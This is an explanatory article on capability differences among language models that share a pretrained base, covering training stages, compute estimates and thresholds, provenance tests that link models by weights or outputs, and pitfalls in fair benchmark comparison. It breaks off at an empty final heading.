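# Capability differences among models built on the same pretrained base

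## Base models, post-training and training compute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the network in stages. The first and broadest stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is an unreliable assistant because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into a chatbot, a reasoning model or a coding agent. A developer can post-train one base model many times, with different data and for different lengths of time. The resulting models, called same-base models, can differ greatly in capability.

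This matters for regulation because some AI laws identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, and for years nearly all of that computation went into pretraining.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

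Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled text and other sources, including a new collection of academic PDFs. At every position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Because that token is already in the text, nobody has to label the data. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and programming languages.

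Mid-training keeps the same task but changes the training data. The developers trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens that favour code, mathematics and question answering, and deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces" (written-out chains of reasoning). They then trained it on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, so that it could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The name Olmo 3 Base refers only to the model that results from all these stages.

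A "base" model may already have been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, finds it unclear whether a "true base model", one with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists, and notes that mid-training overlaps strongly with the first stage of post-training. This complicates comparisons of models built on the same base, because two developers can draw the line between base model and post-training in different places. Any reasoning data used before the two models diverge is common to both and cannot explain a gap between them.

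Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts the next token, but the text is now a prompt followed by a good response. Researchers call this instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Olmo 3, using examples with long reasoning traces for Olmo 3 Think and examples of function calling and direct replies for Olmo 3 Instruct.

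Models can also generate fine-tuning examples. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples. An internal version of the company's reasoning model R1 generated the reasoning examples. An older model drafted the rest, and human annotators checked them. To test how much the choice of examples matters, DeepSeek-AI trained two versions of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, one on short worked solutions and the other on solutions derived from R1. The version trained on R1-derived solutions scored 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 74.6% for the other. Its answers were also about twice as long, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning in each answer.

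Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example contains a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and DPO increases the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers rather than training on example answers. Each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek-AI scored DeepSeek-V3's answers with fixed rules wherever possible, because rules are harder to game. A program compared the final number with the known solution or ran the model's code against test cases. A second model scored essays and other open-ended work.

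DeepSeek-V3's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the rewards provide no training signal. RL of this kind therefore needs a starting model that succeeds at least sometimes.

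Olmo 3 Think went through SFT, DPO and RL, and Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each step. Olmo 3 Instruct went through the same sequence with different data. A third variant, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL. The developers then trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model with RL for longer and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1 Think. All the variants of a given size share the same base model.

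Post-training recipes keep changing. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, with SFT on human demonstrations, followed by RL against a reward model trained on human comparisons. In 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale RL the main part of R1's training recipe. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by 2026 developers were training many specialist models from one starting point and merging their skills back into a single model.

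### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. An Nvidia A100 chip, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so it executes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

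Nobody needs to count the operations one by one, because a simple estimate comes close:

C = 6ND

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6 by counting operations per token. To predict a token, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. This takes about twice as many operations, another 4N, because the computer must calculate the effect of each layer's inputs as well as its weights, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, explains. The total is 6N per token. The estimate leaves out the computation that relates each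 token to earlier ones, which is minor for short passages and grows with their length.

DeepSeek-V3 needs one refinement. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that routes each token through only a few of its many parts. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any given token, and N has to be the active number. With 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining,

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

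Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, eighteen times too many. The hardware figures allow a rough check of the correct estimate. DeepSeek-AI reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, which implies that each chip averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second. That rate is slightly above the A100's peak, but believable for the newer H800 chips that the company used.

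Post-training took another 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. That figure somewhat understates the compute behind the recipe, because it excludes earlier research and the training of the separate reasoning model that produced the fine-tuning data. The proportion is also dated, since by late 2026 some developers were using more chip-hours for RL than for pretraining. The formula also fits RL less well, because generating each answer takes about 2N operations per token before the model learns anything from it, and a developer may discard many answers.

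### Pretraining loss

Compute measures the resources used to train a base model. The usual measure of the resulting model is pretraining loss, its average error in predicting each token of text that the developer kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 25%, the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. A better model that assigns 50% has an error of about 0.69. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower values are better.

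Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls very regularly as compute grows. When developers choose the model's size well, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict how much a larger training run would reduce loss.

Comparing loss between companies is harder because their models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. DeepSeek-AI avoided this problem by measuring loss per byte of text. On a standard collection of English text, DeepSeek-V3's base model did very slightly worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (0.548 bits per byte against 0.542), but on the MATH benchmark it scored 61.6% against 49.0%. Models with nearly the same average loss can evidently differ widely in a particular subject, even before post-training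 begins.

Pretraining loss became a policy matter in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed it as a yardstick for shared safety limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining has produced. Alongside the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, all measured on one fixed sample from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on the RL stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) says more bluntly that the measure misses "at least half the picture". Models built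 on the same base are the extreme case, because they share one pretraining loss however much their capabilities differ.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing finished models therefore requires benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A single benchmark works poorly over long periods, because new models soon all score near 100% on an easy one and older models score zero on a hard one. Two models may also have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

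Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It assumes that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps every score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model half a unit better should score 73%, and one a full unit better 88%. The second half-unit adds less because the benchmark is starting to run out of hard questions.

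Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit relies on overlap between the benchmarks each model was tested on. If one model was tested on A and B and another on B and C, their results on B link A and C. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI rescales them to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, so a gap of a point or two between models may not reflect a real difference.

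Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better than the method predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images. This weakness matters when comparing models built on the same base, because post-training often targets particular skills, and a large improvement in coding alone may barely change the index. Epoch AI adds that developers can train towards popular benchmarks, which inflates the result.

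### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting line at 10²⁶. By the estimate above, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about a third of the European figure. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it before release, and that the data centre's owner can check it. They also argue that it tracks capability, since more compute had reliably meant lower loss and lower loss had tended to mean more capable models. They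 recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and in 2024 they advised counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning typically added around 1%. Models built on the same base allow a direct test of the link between compute and capability because their pretraining compute is identical. If one scores much higher than another, the difference must come from post-training, the effort spent on each answer, or how the test was run.

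## Establishing that two models share a base

We can draw conclusions about later training from equal pretraining compute only if the two models start from the same network. Evidence that they do can come from the developer's documentation, the published configuration and tokenizer, the weights, and the models' outputs. Reading the documentation and configuration takes minutes, so it makes sense to start there, then compare the weights if they are public and fall back on outputs if they are not.

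### Documentation and configuration

A technical report or model card (the description that accompanies a model's weights) is usually the only place where a developer names the exact checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that post-training started from. In its model card for V3.1, for example, DeepSeek names the base model, explains that it was trained further from the original V3 base, and gives the number of tokens used in that further training.

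Parent-model labels on model-sharing sites can be wrong. On Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, uploaders can list a parent model and nobody verifies it. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, checked 101 of these labels against the weights and found two models with no detectable relation to their listed parents. Ritch also found eight fine-tuned models that listed Qwen3-1.7B, a post-trained model from Alibaba, but had weights almost identical to those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Anyone who trusted those eight labels would wrongly treat Alibaba's post-training as part of the shared starting point.

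A model's configuration file lists the network's dimensions. For example, SemiAnalysis' reference page *DeepSeek R1 0528* lists that reasoning model as having 61 layers and a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens. Two models from one base will normally match on such figures, but so will many unrelated models, because developers copy each other's designs. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) easily found seven models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 that other groups had trained from scratch.

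A mismatch in dimensions does not prove that two models have different origins either. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of it, so the two models have different dimensions.

### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives much stronger evidence. It relies on the order of a network's hidden units, the thousands of elements per layer that compute intermediate numbers. This order is arbitrary, since shuffling the units along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. But each unit starts with random weights, and training adjusts those weights without moving the unit. Unit 17 in one model should therefore still resemble unit 17 in another built on the same base, while there is no reason to expect this resemblance between models that started from different random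 weights.

The test compares the incoming weights of every unit in one model's layer with those of every unit in the other's, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. It then measures how well that pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. With four units, a perfect match makes every d zero, so r = 1. If units 1 to 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r = 0. Zhu and colleagues convert each layer's correlation into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between independent models, and combine the layers.

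Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. When they compared Llama 2 with its descendants, the p-values were too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. When they compared it with four independent models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The tester sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value threshold, so a threshold of 1% will flag one unrelated pair in a hundred. Similar training data does not raise this rate. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random weights, and the test did not identify them as related.

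Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues offer a second version that withstands shuffling and works across architectures. It separated related from unrelated models in their experiments, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee. Neither these tests nor Thakur and Khoury's score can establish which model came first, or whether both came from a third.

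Other methods measure a distance between models. Ritch's distance runs from 0 for identical networks to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. The table lists its median values beside those of PhyloLM, an older method that compares only outputs. The two scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Relationship | Distance by weights (Ritch) | Distance by outputs (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|
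| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Model before and after continued pretraining | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Independent models, same developer | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Independent models, different developers | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Independent models from one developer have more similar outputs than a student model and the teacher whose answers it learned from, while the student's and teacher's weights are as far apart as those of unrelated models. Continued pretraining can push a true descendant almost to the maximum distance on Ritch's measure, though there were only nine such pairs. Zhu and colleagues' test works better in this case. It still linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from it, after 750 billion further tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training.

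Raw similarity scores also need a baseline. *modelDNA* (2026) cites one weight-based measure on which unrelated models correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived models above 0.9. A correlation of 0.6 on that measure is therefore not evidence that two models are related.

### Testing outputs alone

When the weights are private, a tester can only send prompts and compare replies. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspected descendant and its candidate parent the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and record how often both produce the same next token. They also measure how often the suspected descendant agrees with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. They infer descent only if the suspected descendant agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with any control.

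Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the gap is nearly eight standard errors, and the random choice of prompts cannot plausibly explain it. The gap could still have a cause other than descent, since two developers who train on similar data may produce unusually similar models. Unlike the p-value from this comparison, Zhu and colleagues' p-value accounts for that possibility, because it directly tests whether the two models' starting weights were independent.

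Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters and report precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90%. This means that 5–10% of the relationships the test identified were wrong, and it missed 10–20% of the real ones. Using more prompts improved recall but reduced precision, because the test began to detect resemblances unrelated to descent. Precision also depended heavily on the controls, and fell below 10% on the more varied of the two benchmarks when only four randomly chosen controls were used.

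Chat formatting can also make a test fail. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) found in *Stemma* that Nikolić and colleagues' test did no better than guessing when it compared base models, prompted with raw text, against suspect models that mostly ran in chat mode. The test worked well again once every model received raw text. Zhang and colleagues' own test uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently picks an unusual wrong answer, since an unrelated model is unlikely to make the same mistake. It detected 87.8% of related pairs and flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

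Even a test with a 1% false-positive rate can mislead when few pairs of models are related. If 100 pairs in 10,000 share an ancestor, a test with that rate that detects 88% of related pairs will find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 99 unrelated pairs.

A developer that recorded the order of its training data can run a better test. Language models remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so a descendant of a model should assign slightly higher probability to the later part of that model's training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test with an exact false-positive rate, provided that the developer shuffled the data. On more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. For most commercial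 models, only the developer has the training order this test requires.

### How much the models share

Common ancestry does not settle what a gap in scores can mean, because related models share very different amounts of training.

The cleanest comparison is between two branches from one base, such as Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, because they share all their pretraining. DeepSeek (2025) trained separate specialists in mathematics, agentic coding and other fields from one V3.2 base, then used their outputs as training data for the final model. Branches can therefore also learn from one another after they separate.

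Sometimes the two "models" are the same set of weights. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and a marker in the prompt template selects between them. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek reports 93.1% with thinking and 66.3% without. The same post-training taught the model both modes, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap.

Further pretraining between releases makes a comparison harder to interpret. DeepSeek's model card for V3.1 describes a two-phase extension of the original V3 base, with 630 billion tokens in one phase and 209 billion in the other, which adds about 6% to the original 14.8 trillion. V3 and V3.1 therefore share most of their pretraining, but a gap between them may come from the extra pretraining, the new post-training or both. For V3.2, DeepSeek started from a V3.1 base checkpoint, changed the attention mechanism and trained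 on another 944 billion tokens.

DeepSeek did separate these causes for one pair of models, using a control of a kind that few developers publish. It gave the last version of V3.1 and an experimental version of V3.2 the same post-training, and the two had similar benchmark results and human preference ratings. The extra pretraining, which was meant to reduce the computation needed to process long inputs, evidently had little effect on overall capability.

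A distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, is easy to assign to the wrong base. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has two model families in its name and uses R1-0528's tokenizer configuration, but DeepSeek made it by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on R1-0528's reasoning. Its weights come only from Qwen, so it shares a base with other versions of Qwen3-8B and not with R1.

Models from rival companies can share a base. Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, and confirmed that it derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

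### Closed models

Outsiders do not have access to the weights or configuration of most leading commercial models. Output tests are also harder to apply to these models, because the developer may hide token probabilities and add its own instructions to every prompt. Zhang and colleagues' test requires the source model's token probabilities to choose its questions, so it cannot be used for many comparisons between two closed models.

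When direct evidence is unavailable, people rely on circumstantial evidence. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, saw that two unnamed models on a chart of Anthropic models had the same dates as public models, and inferred that they were different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. That may be right, but the dates would also match if a company released separately pretrained models together.

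Outsiders can now use figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether two models have equal pretraining loss. Equal loss is better evidence of a shared base, but still not proof. Models built on the same base share its pretraining loss, but separately trained models can also reach nearly the same value, as the bases of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B did. A clear difference in loss on the same text is more informative because it shows that the two bases are not identical, although one could be a further-trained version of the other.

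Model names and version numbers don't establish whether two models share a base. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have different names but were built on the same base, while V3.1, which looks like a minor variant of V3, is separated from it by 839 billion tokens of training.

### Whether a true base model still exists

Developers now add worked reasoning during mid-training. Lambert calls this crucial to scaling RL well, so released bases will probably continue to include it.

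A same-base comparison requires knowing the fork point, which is the last checkpoint both models share, and what training each model received afterwards. The shared checkpoint does not have to be purely pretrained. If two models split before mid-training, then mid-training is one of the differences between them, whatever the developer calls the released base.

Mid-training undermines any claim about how much reasoning training adds to pretraining alone. If the shared checkpoint has already learned from reasoning traces, the gap between it and the finished reasoning model understates the total effect of reasoning training. Researchers can avoid this problem with Olmo 3 by using an earlier checkpoint, but they can't do this with most models.

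### How confidently to describe a pair

Two models can be said to share a base if the developer names the same checkpoint for both. If the documentation doesn't name a base but a weight test with a known false-positive rate links the models, they can be said to have a common ancestor. If one has had further pretraining, the comparison should mention it and give the number of tokens. If the only evidence is an output test with well-chosen controls, the models can be said to "probably" share a base. Matching configurations, equal losses, release dates and version numbers justify no more than "possibly".

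## Comparing models on one base fairly

Even when two models are known to share a base, the gap between their scores depends on the test setup. Differences in prompt format, answer length or random seed can each create a gap of several points, or hide one.

### Prompting and scoring

A base model may continue a question with another question, so testers usually use few-shot prompting. They begin the prompt with several solved examples, and the model continues the pattern.

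The scoring program must then find the answer in the model's output. If it accepts only one format, it will mark correct answers in any other format as wrong, so a chat-style test can make a base model look incapable when it has only formatted its answers badly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends a scorer that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions instead of matching text exactly. Its results may include a formatting failure. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored 3.3% on MATH-500, against 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version and 64.6% for the 7-billion-parameter base. The 1.5B base model could have scored so low because it is smaller than the 7B or because the scorer couldn't find its answers, and someone would have to read the outputs to tell which.

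Xin (2026) ran into this problem in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* and redesigned the test. In the test, a model tracks four letters as they swap between boxes and writes out the arrangement after every swap. In early trials with unlabelled boxes, all the small models got nearly every step wrong. Xin then labelled the boxes, made each step restate its swap and gave every model three worked examples. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen3 models got every step correct up to a chosen point in the solution.

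| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 53.3% | 93.4% |
| 4 billion | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| 8 billion | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| 14 billion | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Post-training made almost no difference at three model sizes, helped a lot at 1.7 billion parameters, and apparently hurt at 8 billion. Xin had switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode, so the table doesn't measure what long reasoning adds. It does show that a base model with a suitable prompt can match its post-trained version on some tasks.

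Xin also compressed the weights of the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model to 4 bits each, which cut its accuracy from 96.2% to 88.3%. A tester who ran one model compressed and the other at full precision could mistake that loss for an effect of training.

Using an identical prompt for both models isn't always fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were most accurate with the chat template used in their training, while some base models may do better with no template. A reasonable compromise is to give both models the same questions and examples, in the format that suits each model.

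Multiple-choice tests can avoid the parsing problem, because the tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, show how this scoring discards information. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 3% and the three wrong ones 4%, 2% and 1%, with the rest spread over other text. The scorer rescales the four to 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, takes the largest and marks the answer wrong. If post-training raises the right option to 6% and the most likely wrong one to 7%, the model still scores zero, although it now gives the right answer twice the probability.

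Schaeffer and colleagues checked how closely different measures of performance correlate with pretraining compute on a set of school science questions. For the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation exceeded 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After the probability was rescaled to the four answer options, that share fell to 40%, and for accuracy it was lower still. Comparing probabilities may therefore reveal differences between two models with equal accuracy.

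### Token budgets, tools and scaffolds

Reasoning models write far more tokens per answer than other models, so a low token limit cuts them off before they finish. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed evaluations with limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When they varied the limit themselves, accuracy fell sharply at the lower settings.

A comparison should give scores at equal token budgets and also at each model's best setting. Scores at equal budgets show which model does more with the same amount of computation. This comparison is cleaner than it would be between unrelated models, because models on one base are usually the same size and so need about the same computation per token. Scores at the best settings show what each model can achieve when the amount of computation matters less, and these are often more important to someone assessing dangerous capabilities.

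Token budgets have to cover a wide range. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Published tests of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, typically stop at about 1 million tokens. Scores on that benchmark and several others kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A test at one small budget can therefore miss much of the difference between an older model and its successor. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting score against tokens used and comparing models at matched points along the curve.

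Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, yet the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching acceleration. Differences in how models use tokens may also explain this gap, according to a note that METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, published on 5 December 2026 (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. If it is right, two models built on the same base could have similar scores when answers are short but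 very different scores when answers are long.

A fair comparison must also give every model the same tools and scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and controls when it stops. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model in their main experiment the same simple scaffold and let it resubmit answers up to 999 times. In one condition the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only acknowledged the submission. Resubmitting improved scores on every benchmark in that experiment. Scores from such a test are not comparable with first-attempt scores and are closer to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

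A shared scaffold may still not elicit each model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what the models can do, since they did not tune for particular benchmarks.

### Seeds and sample size

Many claims about reasoning models rest on AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions a year. For a model with a true accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error of one run is

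SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 30, the standard error of a model's score is √(0.21/30) ≈ 0.084, or about 8 points. Chance alone will often move the score from 70% to 62% or 78%. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times larger, about 12 points, so a gap must be about 23 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Repeating the test removes only part of the error in a model's score. Models usually pick each token partly at random, based on a random seed, so a new seed gives a new set of answers. Suppose a model always solves 15 of the 30 questions and solves each of the others 40% of the time. Its average is 70%, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Averaging ten runs cuts that to 2.0. But the choice of these 30 questions, out of all those the contest might have set, adds another 5.5 points of error, which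 repeats don't reduce. The combined error therefore falls only from 8.4 to 5.8 points. Using more questions would reduce it further, and so would a paired test, which compares two models question by question.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the variation between runs by testing nine models with 20 seeds each, and they report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks more like a range, because the standard deviation can't be much above 9 points if answers to the 30 questions on AIME 2024 vary independently, and their main results list none above 8.9 on that contest. Even so, a single run on AIME 2024 can't establish a gap of a few points. They recommend at least ten runs.

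They also found large effects from settings that papers often leave out:

- Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8 points.
- Running the same model on different computing clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.
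- Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score unchanged and moved another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

With these settings controlled, many published gains disappeared. Open-RS is a set of three small models made by applying RL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points, but in the re-test the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0% and kept a similar lead on AIME 2025.

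The choice of baseline can matter as much as the noise. RL raised the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4% in a version called Oat-Zero, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base scored 82.9%. A paper that reported only the first comparison would make the RL method look better than the ordinary alternative. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that RL gave modest gains, but they tested small models from early 2025, so their result shouldn't be extended to the much larger RL runs of leading developers.

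Training the same base twice with the same recipe can produce models with different scores, and running one finished model again doesn't reveal this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds, which changed only the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The models always took the most likely token, which removed randomness from their answers. The variation between training runs was still roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. This variation matters for claims that one training method beats another, but not for choosing the better of two released models, which are already fixed.

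When a result fails to reproduce, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, advises looking for a changed software library or script before attributing the failure to the seed.

### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on questions of the same type as the benchmark's, without using the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that this practice explains much of the apparent progress from older to newer base models. They don't regard it as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it.

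They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe putting instruction data into pretraining. Then they fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new,

where r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α is the rate at which they then rise. The variable "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

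Next they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each test, then tested them again. The practice data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The practice helped older models a great deal but newer ones only a little, as you would expect if the newer models had already trained on similar data.

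This much shared training did not make all models alike. Scores after the fine-tuning still rose steadily with pretraining compute, and followed it more closely than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the effect deliberately. They trained copies of the older models on practice data, which gave them leads of 9 and 22 points over the originals, and then removed those leads by training both groups further on the same data.

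The practice required very little compute. Three passes through the 30 million tokens of multiple-choice data total 90 million tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Llama 2. Large differences in benchmark scores can evidently come from training that would add almost nothing to a model's total under a compute threshold.

The newer models' gains can still be useful despite this result. A model that answers well without extra practice is more useful to most people than one that needs it, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that newer, smaller models match older, larger ones that cost more to run. The result also may not apply to long-running agents or heavy RL, because the tests were short and the main experiments used base models.

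Fine-tuning two models from one base on the same task data helps test whether a gap between them comes from unequal practice. The models share any practice from before the fork point, but their post-training gives them different amounts. If fine-tuning closes the gap, the weaker model needed only a little practice to catch up. If the gap remains, lack of practice is probably not the main cause. The tester should report both models' scores before and after fine-tuning, since short-answer practice might also close the gap by damaging the stronger model's long reasoning. The check requires fine-tuning both models, which outsiders often can't do with commercial ones.

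### Leaked test questions

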